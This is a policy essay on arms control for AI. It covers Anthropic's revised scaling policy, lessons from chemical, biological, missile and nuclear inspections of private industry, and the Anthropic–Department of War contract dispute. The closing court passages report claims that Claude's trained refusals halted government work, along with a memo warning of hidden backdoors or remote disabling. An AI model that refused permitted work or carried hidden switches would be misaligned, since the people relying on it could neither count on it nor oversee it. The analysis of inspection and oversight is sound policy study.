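Anthropic's main reason resembles the game. Its new policy describes a "collective action problem", in which the overall risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Sofi reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic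 and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators.

Anthropic's argument is about the safety of the world, not its own profits. If Anthropic is sincere, good values do not remove the dilemma, because a company that cares about safety can conclude that it should not stop alone, just as one that cares only about money can. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including an "anti-regulatory political climate" and future security standards that no company could meet alone.

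The change was smaller than it may sound. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy had already allowed it to relax them if a competitor pressed ahead without similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But this is not a promise to pause, so rivals and regulators cannot rely on it.

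Some readers thought the old promise had been worth little. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. This is mostly right about enforcement, since no outsider could make Anthropic pause. But it gives too little weight to the damage to Anthropic's reputation, which Williams and Freund think was a real risk because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. In the terms used above, the old policy came with some L, but Anthropic could reduce it by rewriting the policy before releasing such a model.

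Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. This is close to complying as long as the others do. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Verification could supply that information, so companies that want to slow down together have their own reason to want inspectors.

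Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic's reasoning about collective action committed it to lobbying for tougher rules, and that it did not seem to be doing enough of this. They recognised that the politics were difficult, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. The facts of early 2026 make their criticism hard to answer. In the game, a developer that would lose too much by complying alone should want a penalty that binds everyone, and should be willing to spend money and political favour to get one.

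Anthropic has since done more. In June it called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In the autumn Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and in November he proposed legislation. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even when they have obeyed the law he proposes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic is now clearly asking for rules, though asking for them is much easier for a company than slowing down.

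Competition continued after Amodei called for a slowdown. In September, three sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The game predicts this behaviour from a company that wants everyone to slow down but has no assurance that others will.

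### Does trust sell?

Penalties would be unnecessary if customers rewarded compliance enough. In the game, an advantage worth more than 1 to any developer that complied would have the same effect as the penalty. Amodei believes something like this already happens. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which "market-like forces" spread responsible practices through the industry. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

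CNAS finds some support for the idea that commercial incentives favor security, but only in parts of the market. Businesses tend to want AI that is safe and secure, because failures could expose them to legal liability or damage their reputation. Industry insiders generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue for AI models, so developers may compete to show that theirs are reliable. Consumers are less likely to care about risks that fall mainly on other people. Chip makers have a commercial incentive to sell everywhere, including in China, which conflicts with the American aim of keeping a lead.

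CNAS judges all this by US national security interests, which differ from the aims of arms control. A chip sold to China weakens the American lead, but it does not undermine Rule A if inspectors know where it is and can monitor its use. An American developer racing to stay ahead of China may serve the US interest in leadership and still have strong reasons to hide a training run.

Even careful business customers have trouble identifying safe AI products. Developers publish safety information in different formats and mostly for specialists, so CNAS doubts that a company choosing between products can make much use of it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they cannot work out the risk. If buyers cannot tell a safe model from a risky one, they cannot choose to pay more for the safe one, and its developer cannot recover its spending on safety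 through a higher price.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company wants other developers to do the same. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. This small test suggests that a developer can slow down a little, at some sacrifice, without investors punishing it.

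This is weak evidence that companies profit from being trusted. The share price moved on a single morning, in the month the stock began trading, while rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay also costs the company much less than an indefinite pause would, and its current products stay on sale. Days before Anthropic went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, yet the share sale was a great success. Investors may have been rewarding the company's general reputation for care, which the specialists' judgement seems to have done little to damage.

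Mowshowitz also doubts the race to the top. He argues that by staying at the front, Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which he considers still far from adequate. He also suspects that some recruits tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

For arms control, the main weakness of the claim is that customers want safety for themselves. A bank wants a model that will not leak its accounts. It gains nothing from knowing that the developer declared the training run to a joint secretariat, so it has little reason to pay extra for compliance with Rule A. CNAS recommends several ways to strengthen the market's rewards, which correspond to the terms in the condition for deterrence. Mandatory disclosure would raise the chance of detection, clearer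 liability would raise the loss if caught, and governments could make honesty more profitable by refusing to buy from companies that fall short.

That last measure is the most promising for Rule B, where the army is the customer. If the army bought only weapons with an approval step that the contractor could not bypass, contractors would compete to build the best approval step. But an army that wanted to be able to skip the approval step would not set this condition, and its suppliers would have no commercial reason to suggest it.

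## How earlier treaties brought private industry under inspection

Arms inspectors have monitored private companies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens commercial chemical plants in 193 countries to international inspection, and the main American chemical industry association lobbied for it. For almost 13 years, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gate of a privately run missile plant in Utah. The American drug industry resisted much of a similar inspection plan for biological weapons, which the US government rejected in 2001. The companies in all three cases had valuable secrets, so secrecy alone cannot explain why inspection worked in the first two and never began in the third.

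### Three lists and two thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Companies make plastics with phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The treaty therefore puts chemicals on three lists, called schedules, by how much legitimate use they have. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them in bulk might be able to switch to weapons. Governments must declare any site that makes more than a certain amount in a year, and inspectors may visit the larger ones.

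| Group | Example | Declared above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no uses outside weapons | Sulfur mustard | 100 grams | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: small-scale commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial uses | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | 200 tonnes |

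India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, though for Schedule 3 chemicals the ratio is below seven. A company that makes 100 tonnes a year of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, declares its production but never receives a routine inspection. This keeps inspection affordable but leaves many declarations unchecked.

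### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a British company makes 350 tonnes of triethanolamine a year. The chemical is used in toiletries and detergents, but a weapons maker could turn it into nitrogen mustard, so it is on Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's verification annex, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules for such plants.

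Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company reports to its own government. In Britain, the national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The authority then sends the national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague.

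Britain has to declare the plant twice for each year of production. The first declaration covers what the company expects to make and is due at least 60 days before the year begins. If the company later plans extra production, Britain must report it at least five days before it starts. The second declaration covers what the plant actually made and is due within 90 days of the year's end. Both name the company, the building, the chemical and the purpose of production. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains that the threshold applies to the whole site, so the company could not avoid declaring by dividing the work between two buildings.

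The company selects a range for its output on the form, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes, instead of giving an exact figure, so a competitor could learn little about its sales. Other governments can ask the OPCW for a list of declared sites, which would show them where the plant is and that it makes triethanolamine, but not its output range.

At 350 tonnes, the plant is open to inspection. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites at random, giving weight to fair geographical spread and to what it knows about each plant. It must notify the British government at least 120 hours before inspectors reach the site, and they may stay no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to a longer visit.

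The inspectors check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can inspect the area where ingredients arrive, the pipes, the outside of the reactor, and the storage and waste treatment areas. They may take samples and analyse them on the spot. They need British agreement to read records, send a sample to an outside laboratory or look at other parts of the site.

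Managed access protects the company's secrets during the visit. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC* describes how managers might switch off computers, lock up documents, cover sensitive equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors may take samples. In return, the inspected side must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns another way. If the British company covered a control panel that displayed its recipe, for example, it might offer a sample of the product instead. Government escorts accompany the inspectors. Their duties include protecting the plant's confidential information and clearing up ambiguities, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

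The inspectors hand over preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing and a final factual report within ten days. The report is confidential, and the British government can comment on it. If something remains unexplained, the OPCW raises it with the government, which is the party to the treaty, and leaves the government to deal with the company.

The OPCW planned 200 inspections of industry in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. It also limits how many each country receives. For Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants together, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites would have at most eight such inspections a year. In a country with 1,000 sites, the average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years, although larger ones would be inspected more often.

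### Challenge inspection

A government that wanted nerve agent would probably not make it at a declared plant. The convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. Inspectors can set out with as little as 12 hours' notice. Managed access applies here too, and the two sides may have more to negotiate because the site may be secret for reasons unrelated to chemicals.

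No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation is a serious diplomatic act, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The right may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much. The inspectors cannot start an investigation on their own initiative. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organisation's head said that alleged chemical attacks had been increasing, and reminded governments that only they could act on such allegations.

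### Why chemical companies backed the treaty

American negotiators involved the chemical industry early. In 1978 the US delegation invited the industry's leading American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, to advise it. Associations from Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own delegations. According to the Arms Control Association, the American companies helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality, and then pledged "unqualified support" for the result.

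Fred Webber, who headed the manufacturers' association, told the US Senate in 1997 that the industry had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics, above all about proprietary information. He said that companies had helped to write the inspection and record-keeping rules and then put them through "live-fire tests over and over again" (Federation of American Scientists, *Industry, business support CWC*). These practice inspections probably reassured managers more than a promise of confidentiality would have, because managers could see what an inspector learned in a day at a real plant.

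The companies also had money at stake, because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years, and anyone exporting a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member needs a certificate from the receiving government stating what it will be used for and by whom. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, these rules would have restricted American exporters. The association estimated that this would put $600 million a year at risk, a figure quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. Webber's letter to the Senate, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, put the industry's exports at $60 billion, so the threatened sales were about 1% of the total. Exporters could foresee that loss, while inspection would take most of them a day or so every few years.

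An executive of the association complained that every senator he lobbied acted surprised to hear that a chemical company favoured the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

Businesses disagreed about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that as many as 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties, that most of them did not know it, and that trial inspections had shown a risk to trade secrets. Owners of smaller firms told the Senate that the treaty would burden them. The critics had a point about the uneven burden, since a small manufacturer with no exports would fill in the same forms as a large one and gain nothing from the trade rules. But the exporters had better lobbyists, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it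 came into force.

Industry's support has had limits since then. The United States was late in declaring its commercial plants, so inspectors could not visit them. As a result, European countries received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998, and their governments protested, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The International Council of Chemical Associations, or ICCA, still supports the convention but objects when the OPCW moves into general chemical safety, which the ICCA sees as outside the treaty.

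### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In 1995 a group of its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits, modeled largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention. After six and a half years, the group's chairman had a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes. This ended the negotiation, because the group worked by consensus.

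The drug industry had opposed important parts of the plan for years. Its American trade association, PhRMA, argued that its members had far more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals. By one estimate, the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion, and a visitor might be able to carry the microbe out on a sleeve. In 1996 PhRMA endorsed the protocol's goals but rejected routine visits to declared plants. It would accept an inspection only after an allegation, and only if three-quarters of an executive council voted for it, whereas under the chemical treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against it. PhRMA also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was proprietary, which would have let a company keep inspectors from seeing a weapon by calling it proprietary.

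The government handled these companies much worse than it had the chemical makers. In 1994 the State Department arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The visit went badly and made the industry warier of inspections. When the White House drew up a new negotiating position in 1998, it did not consult PhRMA. The Arms Control Association warned that year that the resulting antagonism could keep the Senate from approving the protocol.

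Trade secrets were only one of several reasons Mahley gave for the rejection. In his speech (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), he first argued that biological arms control could not copy the approach used for chemical weapons. For economic reasons, chemical weapons ingredients are made in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find an undeclared plant of this kind, they already have a reason to ask questions. By contrast, almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, whose number and locations kept changing. Governments would have had to declare a nearly arbitrary sample of these sites, and inspectors would then have visited only some of those declared.

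He also wanted to protect American biodefence, the research that prepares for a germ attack. He said that declarations broad enough to catch a cheat would expose the programme, while narrower ones could miss one. Some other governments wanted the protocol to replace existing export controls, but Washington refused. He also argued that even a plant's overall capacity could reveal commercial secrets such as the size of its market, and that a company using its right to cover equipment might attract suspicion if it covered a lot.

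Some critics blamed the drug companies for the outcome. Mahley said it was "incorrect" to say that their lobbying had decided the matter, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His denial proves little by itself, since a negotiator would say that in either case, but other evidence supports him. The Defense Department and the CIA had their own secret biodefence work to protect. PhRMA had said it could accept inspections based on allegations, and Mahley said at the same news conference that these might have some value, yet his government rejected the whole text. A government acting only for the industry could have asked for a protocol with challenge inspections and no routine visits.

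The companies probably had more influence at an earlier stage, when they pressed for limits on access. The US government brought many of these limits into the negotiations, which made the protocol less able to catch violators. The government could then argue, with some justification, that it would catch none. The drug industry's objections made the text easier to reject, but the biodefence programme and the number of laboratories would have been serious obstacles even if the companies had supported the protocol.

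Those companies might have become friendlier to inspections. In 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior people from drug and biotechnology companies, who drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. Chemical companies had done this kind of work before their treaty was finished, but the drug and biotechnology companies did it three years too late.

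### Watching the gate in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, provided for narrower inspection of private industry. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country that had made the missiles. The Soviet Union chose Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had produced rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the treaty, it was the only American defence plant that Soviet inspectors ever monitored continuously.

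From July 1988 the inspectors could watch the plant around the clock and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go in. Hercules was still making rocket motors there, behind a two-mile fence, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles passed through each week. The inspectors monitored everything that left. They could inspect a vehicle if its cargo was large enough to be a Pershing II first stage, which meant longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. If a vehicle held a large covered object, the Americans had to show that the object was not a banned missile or stage. Smaller cargo went through without further inspection.

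The size rule protected most of the company's work. Drawings, fuel recipes, test results and small components could leave the plant unseen because none could be a missile. American escorts accompanied the inspectors and confirmed their measurements, and every employee was trained in security and the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Utah Town’s Residents Are Ready for the Russians* (1987) reports that the wider Hercules complex also made motors for two missiles the treaty did not ban, the MX and the Trident II. The fence enclosed only one of the complex's several plants. The protection was not complete, because the inspectors sometimes examined large motors that came out.

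The American inspectors at Votkinsk, the Soviet plant inspected in return, had a harder job. They had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the similar but permitted SS-25, which Votkinsk was still assembling. The missiles' second stages differed by 20 centimetres, at 2.87 and 3.07 metres. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine that could measure a stage inside its closed railway car, and eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Private industry also worked on the inspecting side, with a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft supplying up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors.

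Other inspections under the same treaty allowed more access inside plants. At a General Dynamics plant in California, Soviet inspectors could open doors and search any container big enough to hold a banned component. The company had covered secret projects with tarpaulins, which the inspectors could lift just long enough to see that no launcher was underneath, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant*.

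Hercules cooperated, though only "after a difficult start", according to the American general in charge. It had little to gain from cheating because it had already stopped making the banned motors. A company spokesman put missile work at 75% to 80% of its Magna operation, and it did that work for the government that had signed the treaty. INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired, but American monitors stayed on at Votkinsk under a later arms treaty, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

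### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards also reach private plants, such as the power stations of Japan's electricity companies. The operator measures its uranium and plutonium, its government reports the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors check them. For any period, they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

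If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and ends with 1,018, then 2 kilograms are missing. Inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so even a small percentage error matters at a large plant. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Because they check how much material is present, a company can often show that it has diverted nothing without explaining how its process works.

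### What carries over to Rule A

None of these inspection bodies has authority over AI companies, so Rule A needs its own institutions, but they could borrow a good deal from the existing ones. Developers and cloud providers could declare their large runs to a national authority, give the size of each run as a range, and receive inspectors under managed access. It would also make sense to set a lower threshold for declarations than for inspections, because declarations of runs just below the inspection threshold would give inspectors an early sign that a developer was splitting a large run into smaller ones.

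Because chips can be counted, nuclear accounting may suit them better than chemical sampling. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days provide 24 million chip-hours. An inspector could subtract the declared training, other recorded work and idle time, then ask about the remainder. A missing million chip-hours would be about 4% of the site's capacity, too little to hide a run that needed the site's full capacity. But inspectors cannot remeasure past computing as they can reweigh uranium, so equipment that the company cannot alter has to record the computing as it happens.

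For the same reason, five days' notice would be far too long. A chemical company that tried to clean out a reactor in that time might leave traces that sampling could detect, but a data centre's operator can delete its files in minutes. Permanent inspectors at the gate, like those at Magna, could count the chips going in and out, since server racks are bulky. They could not catch a finished model leaving, because it can be sent over a cable or carried out on a pocket-sized drive, which would be too small to inspect under the size rule that protected Hercules's secrets.

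Definitions and the pace of change are a bigger problem. The chemical schedules did not change until 2019, when governments added a family of nerve agents after an attempted assassination in England. A given amount of phosgene is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, but a fixed computation threshold would catch less each year as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Nineteen years passed between the American invitation to chemical companies in 1978 and the treaty's entry into force. Rule A would have to take effect sooner, and a technical body would need the power to change the threshold without a new treaty. That would be a lot to ask of governments, because they would have to accept limits they had not yet seen.

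The number of sites depends on the threshold. If it is high, the relevant data centres are large and conspicuous, and an undeclared one would look suspicious, as Mahley described for chemical plants. If it is low enough to include thousands of small clusters that owners can rent out or rearrange in a week, Rule A starts to resemble the biological protocol. Governments should probably prefer a high threshold they can enforce, even though it misses some dangerous models.

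Trade could be a strong incentive for companies. A few firms make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply anyone outside it, and a developer without chips would lose much more than 1% of its sales. The agreement could also offer Nvidia access to Chinese customers, provided that inspectors could track the chips. The chemical industry supported its treaty partly because it would have lost exports by staying out, and a chip maker might support an AI agreement for the same reason. But the United States restricts chip sales to China to preserve its lead, and it would have to give up some of that lead to offer this access. The chemical treaty's trade rules required no such sacrifice.

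The difference in companies' motives may matter more than any of these. A chemical company has no commercial reason to make nerve agent in secret. The worry is mainly that its government will order it to, so a visit every few decades can be enough to ensure that companies that mean to comply keep doing so. An AI developer may want to hide a training run for its own profit. If inspections were as rare as those at the average site in a country with 1,000 chemical plants, and so had a 2% chance of catching it, a developer that stood to gain $500 million would be deterred only by a loss above $25 billion. Rule A would therefore need much closer monitoring than the chemical treaty, and companies would have more reason to object. Inspectors would also have to see enough to check compliance without revealing the developer's methods to a rival, which was easier when a piece of cloth could hide the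 sensitive parts of a reactor.

### What carries over to Rule B

Very little of this transfers to Rule B. Inspectors cannot weigh an army's decisions to fire as they would a stockpile, and no threshold would be low enough, because a single unauthorised strike breaks the rule. There is also no test that can settle what counts as authorising a strike, whereas chemists could test whether a substance met the chemical treaty's definitions.

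Counting sites would not help much either. Relatively few contractors build armed drones, and inspectors could stand at their gates, as the Soviets did at Magna, and count the drones that leave. But while the banned and permitted missiles at Votkinsk differed by 20 centimetres, a drone that waits for approval may be physically identical to one that does not.

Trade rewards would also be weaker for defence contractors than they were for chemical companies, because weapons are a defence contractor's main business. Chemical weapons were never a significant business for the companies that lobbied for the convention, so those companies could give them up at no cost and protect other sales worth an estimated $600 million a year. Members of an AI treaty could agree to buy only from contractors that build in an approval step, but this would matter much less to a company that sells mainly to its own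 army than to one with many foreign customers.

Managed access to contractors could still help inspectors check whether the army was using software with an approval step. Inspectors could examine the approval software with the targeting methods hidden, and record a digital fingerprint of that version. They could later compare it with the version on a weapon in service, much as a chemical inspector compares a plant with its declaration. This would not show whether an officer had made a real decision at each use.

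Challenge inspection is the closest model for checking targeting decisions. After a suspicious strike, another government could demand the logs and interviews with the officers involved. The army would reply that these contained military secrets, and it would often be right. In 2001 the United States rejected a weaker form of inspection partly to protect its biodefence laboratories, which it insisted were legal. Persuading a government to show a rival how its forces choose targets during a war would be harder still, and cooperation from Palantir or Anduril would not remove the government's objection.

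## Contracts that limit military use

A government can bind its AI suppliers without a treaty, through the contracts it already signs with them. A contract can forbid an army to use a model in certain ways, require a weapon to have an approval step, or require record-keeping that would help a later inspection. These terms differ in who can enforce them.

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses of a supplier's product. If the supplier learns of a breach, it can end the service or sue. The restriction is harder to enforce if the supplier sells through another company, because under American law a subcontractor generally has no contract with the government and so cannot sue it for breach of contract.

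A performance or audit requirement binds the supplier instead. If a contractor promises an approval step that operators cannot bypass and delivers a drone without one, the government can reject the drone, withhold payment or end the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills for something it did not deliver can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee can sue on the government's behalf. But if the army paid knowing that the step was missing, the Supreme Court treats that as very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The act therefore does very little to deter a contractor from leaving out the approval step at the army's request.

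An evidence term requires a party to produce information, such as logs, or to admit inspectors. It can also require a contractor to pass the same duty to its subcontractors. Under the US defence department's standard cybersecurity clause, for example, contractors must report an intrusion within 72 hours and include the clause in many of their subcontracts. The government usually holds these rights against the supplier, which rarely has any right to inspect an army.

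| Term | Example for Rule A | Example for Rule B | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | A cloud provider forbids undeclared training runs above the threshold | A developer forbids armies to use its model for strikes that no human has authorised | The supplier |
| Performance or audit requirement | A government buys only from developers that declare their runs | A government requires an approval step that operators cannot bypass | The government, as buyer |
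| Evidence term | A cloud provider must keep records of chip use | A contractor must log approvals and software updates | Whoever the contract entitles to the records |

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best-documented dispute over a use restriction is between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Much of what follows comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out facts that neither side disputed.

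American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers allowed them to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the department did not seem to object to these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

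The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a product for any purpose the law permits, so the supplier cannot set stricter limits than the law does.

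Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That second reason would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough. Rule B makes no exception for reliable models, so even a supplier that held firm on Anthropic's terms might one day allow an army to do something that Rule B would still prohibit.

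Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Michael later stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander would have good reason to object to making such a call during an operation, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

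The department became more suspicious because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

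On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Anthropic could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national defence.

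Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice the same day that it was a supply chain risk.

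### The August ruling

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they are separate sources of authority. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under one of the statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there and in a federal district court in California.

The California case concerned a procurement law that Congress developed in 2010, when it was worried about attacks on military networks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August.

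The district court held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and that the designation was arbitrary. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The government later abandoned much of this reasoning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, which the court thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

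The ruling did not protect the restrictions themselves. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and her earlier injunction had not required it to use Claude. If her decision stands, a company can refuse an any-lawful-use clause without the government blacklisting it for speaking out, but the department can still buy a model from a supplier that accepts the clause.

### The September ruling

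The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

The appeals court was reluctant to interfere from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

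On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. His reasons were that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that these refusals had more than once stopped work for government users, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

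Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports the majority's answer that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority considered good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

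The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department was giving it work. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history, because the restrictions were just as old as the advocacy and the department had accepted both. In her view, the change in early 2026 was that the argument became public.

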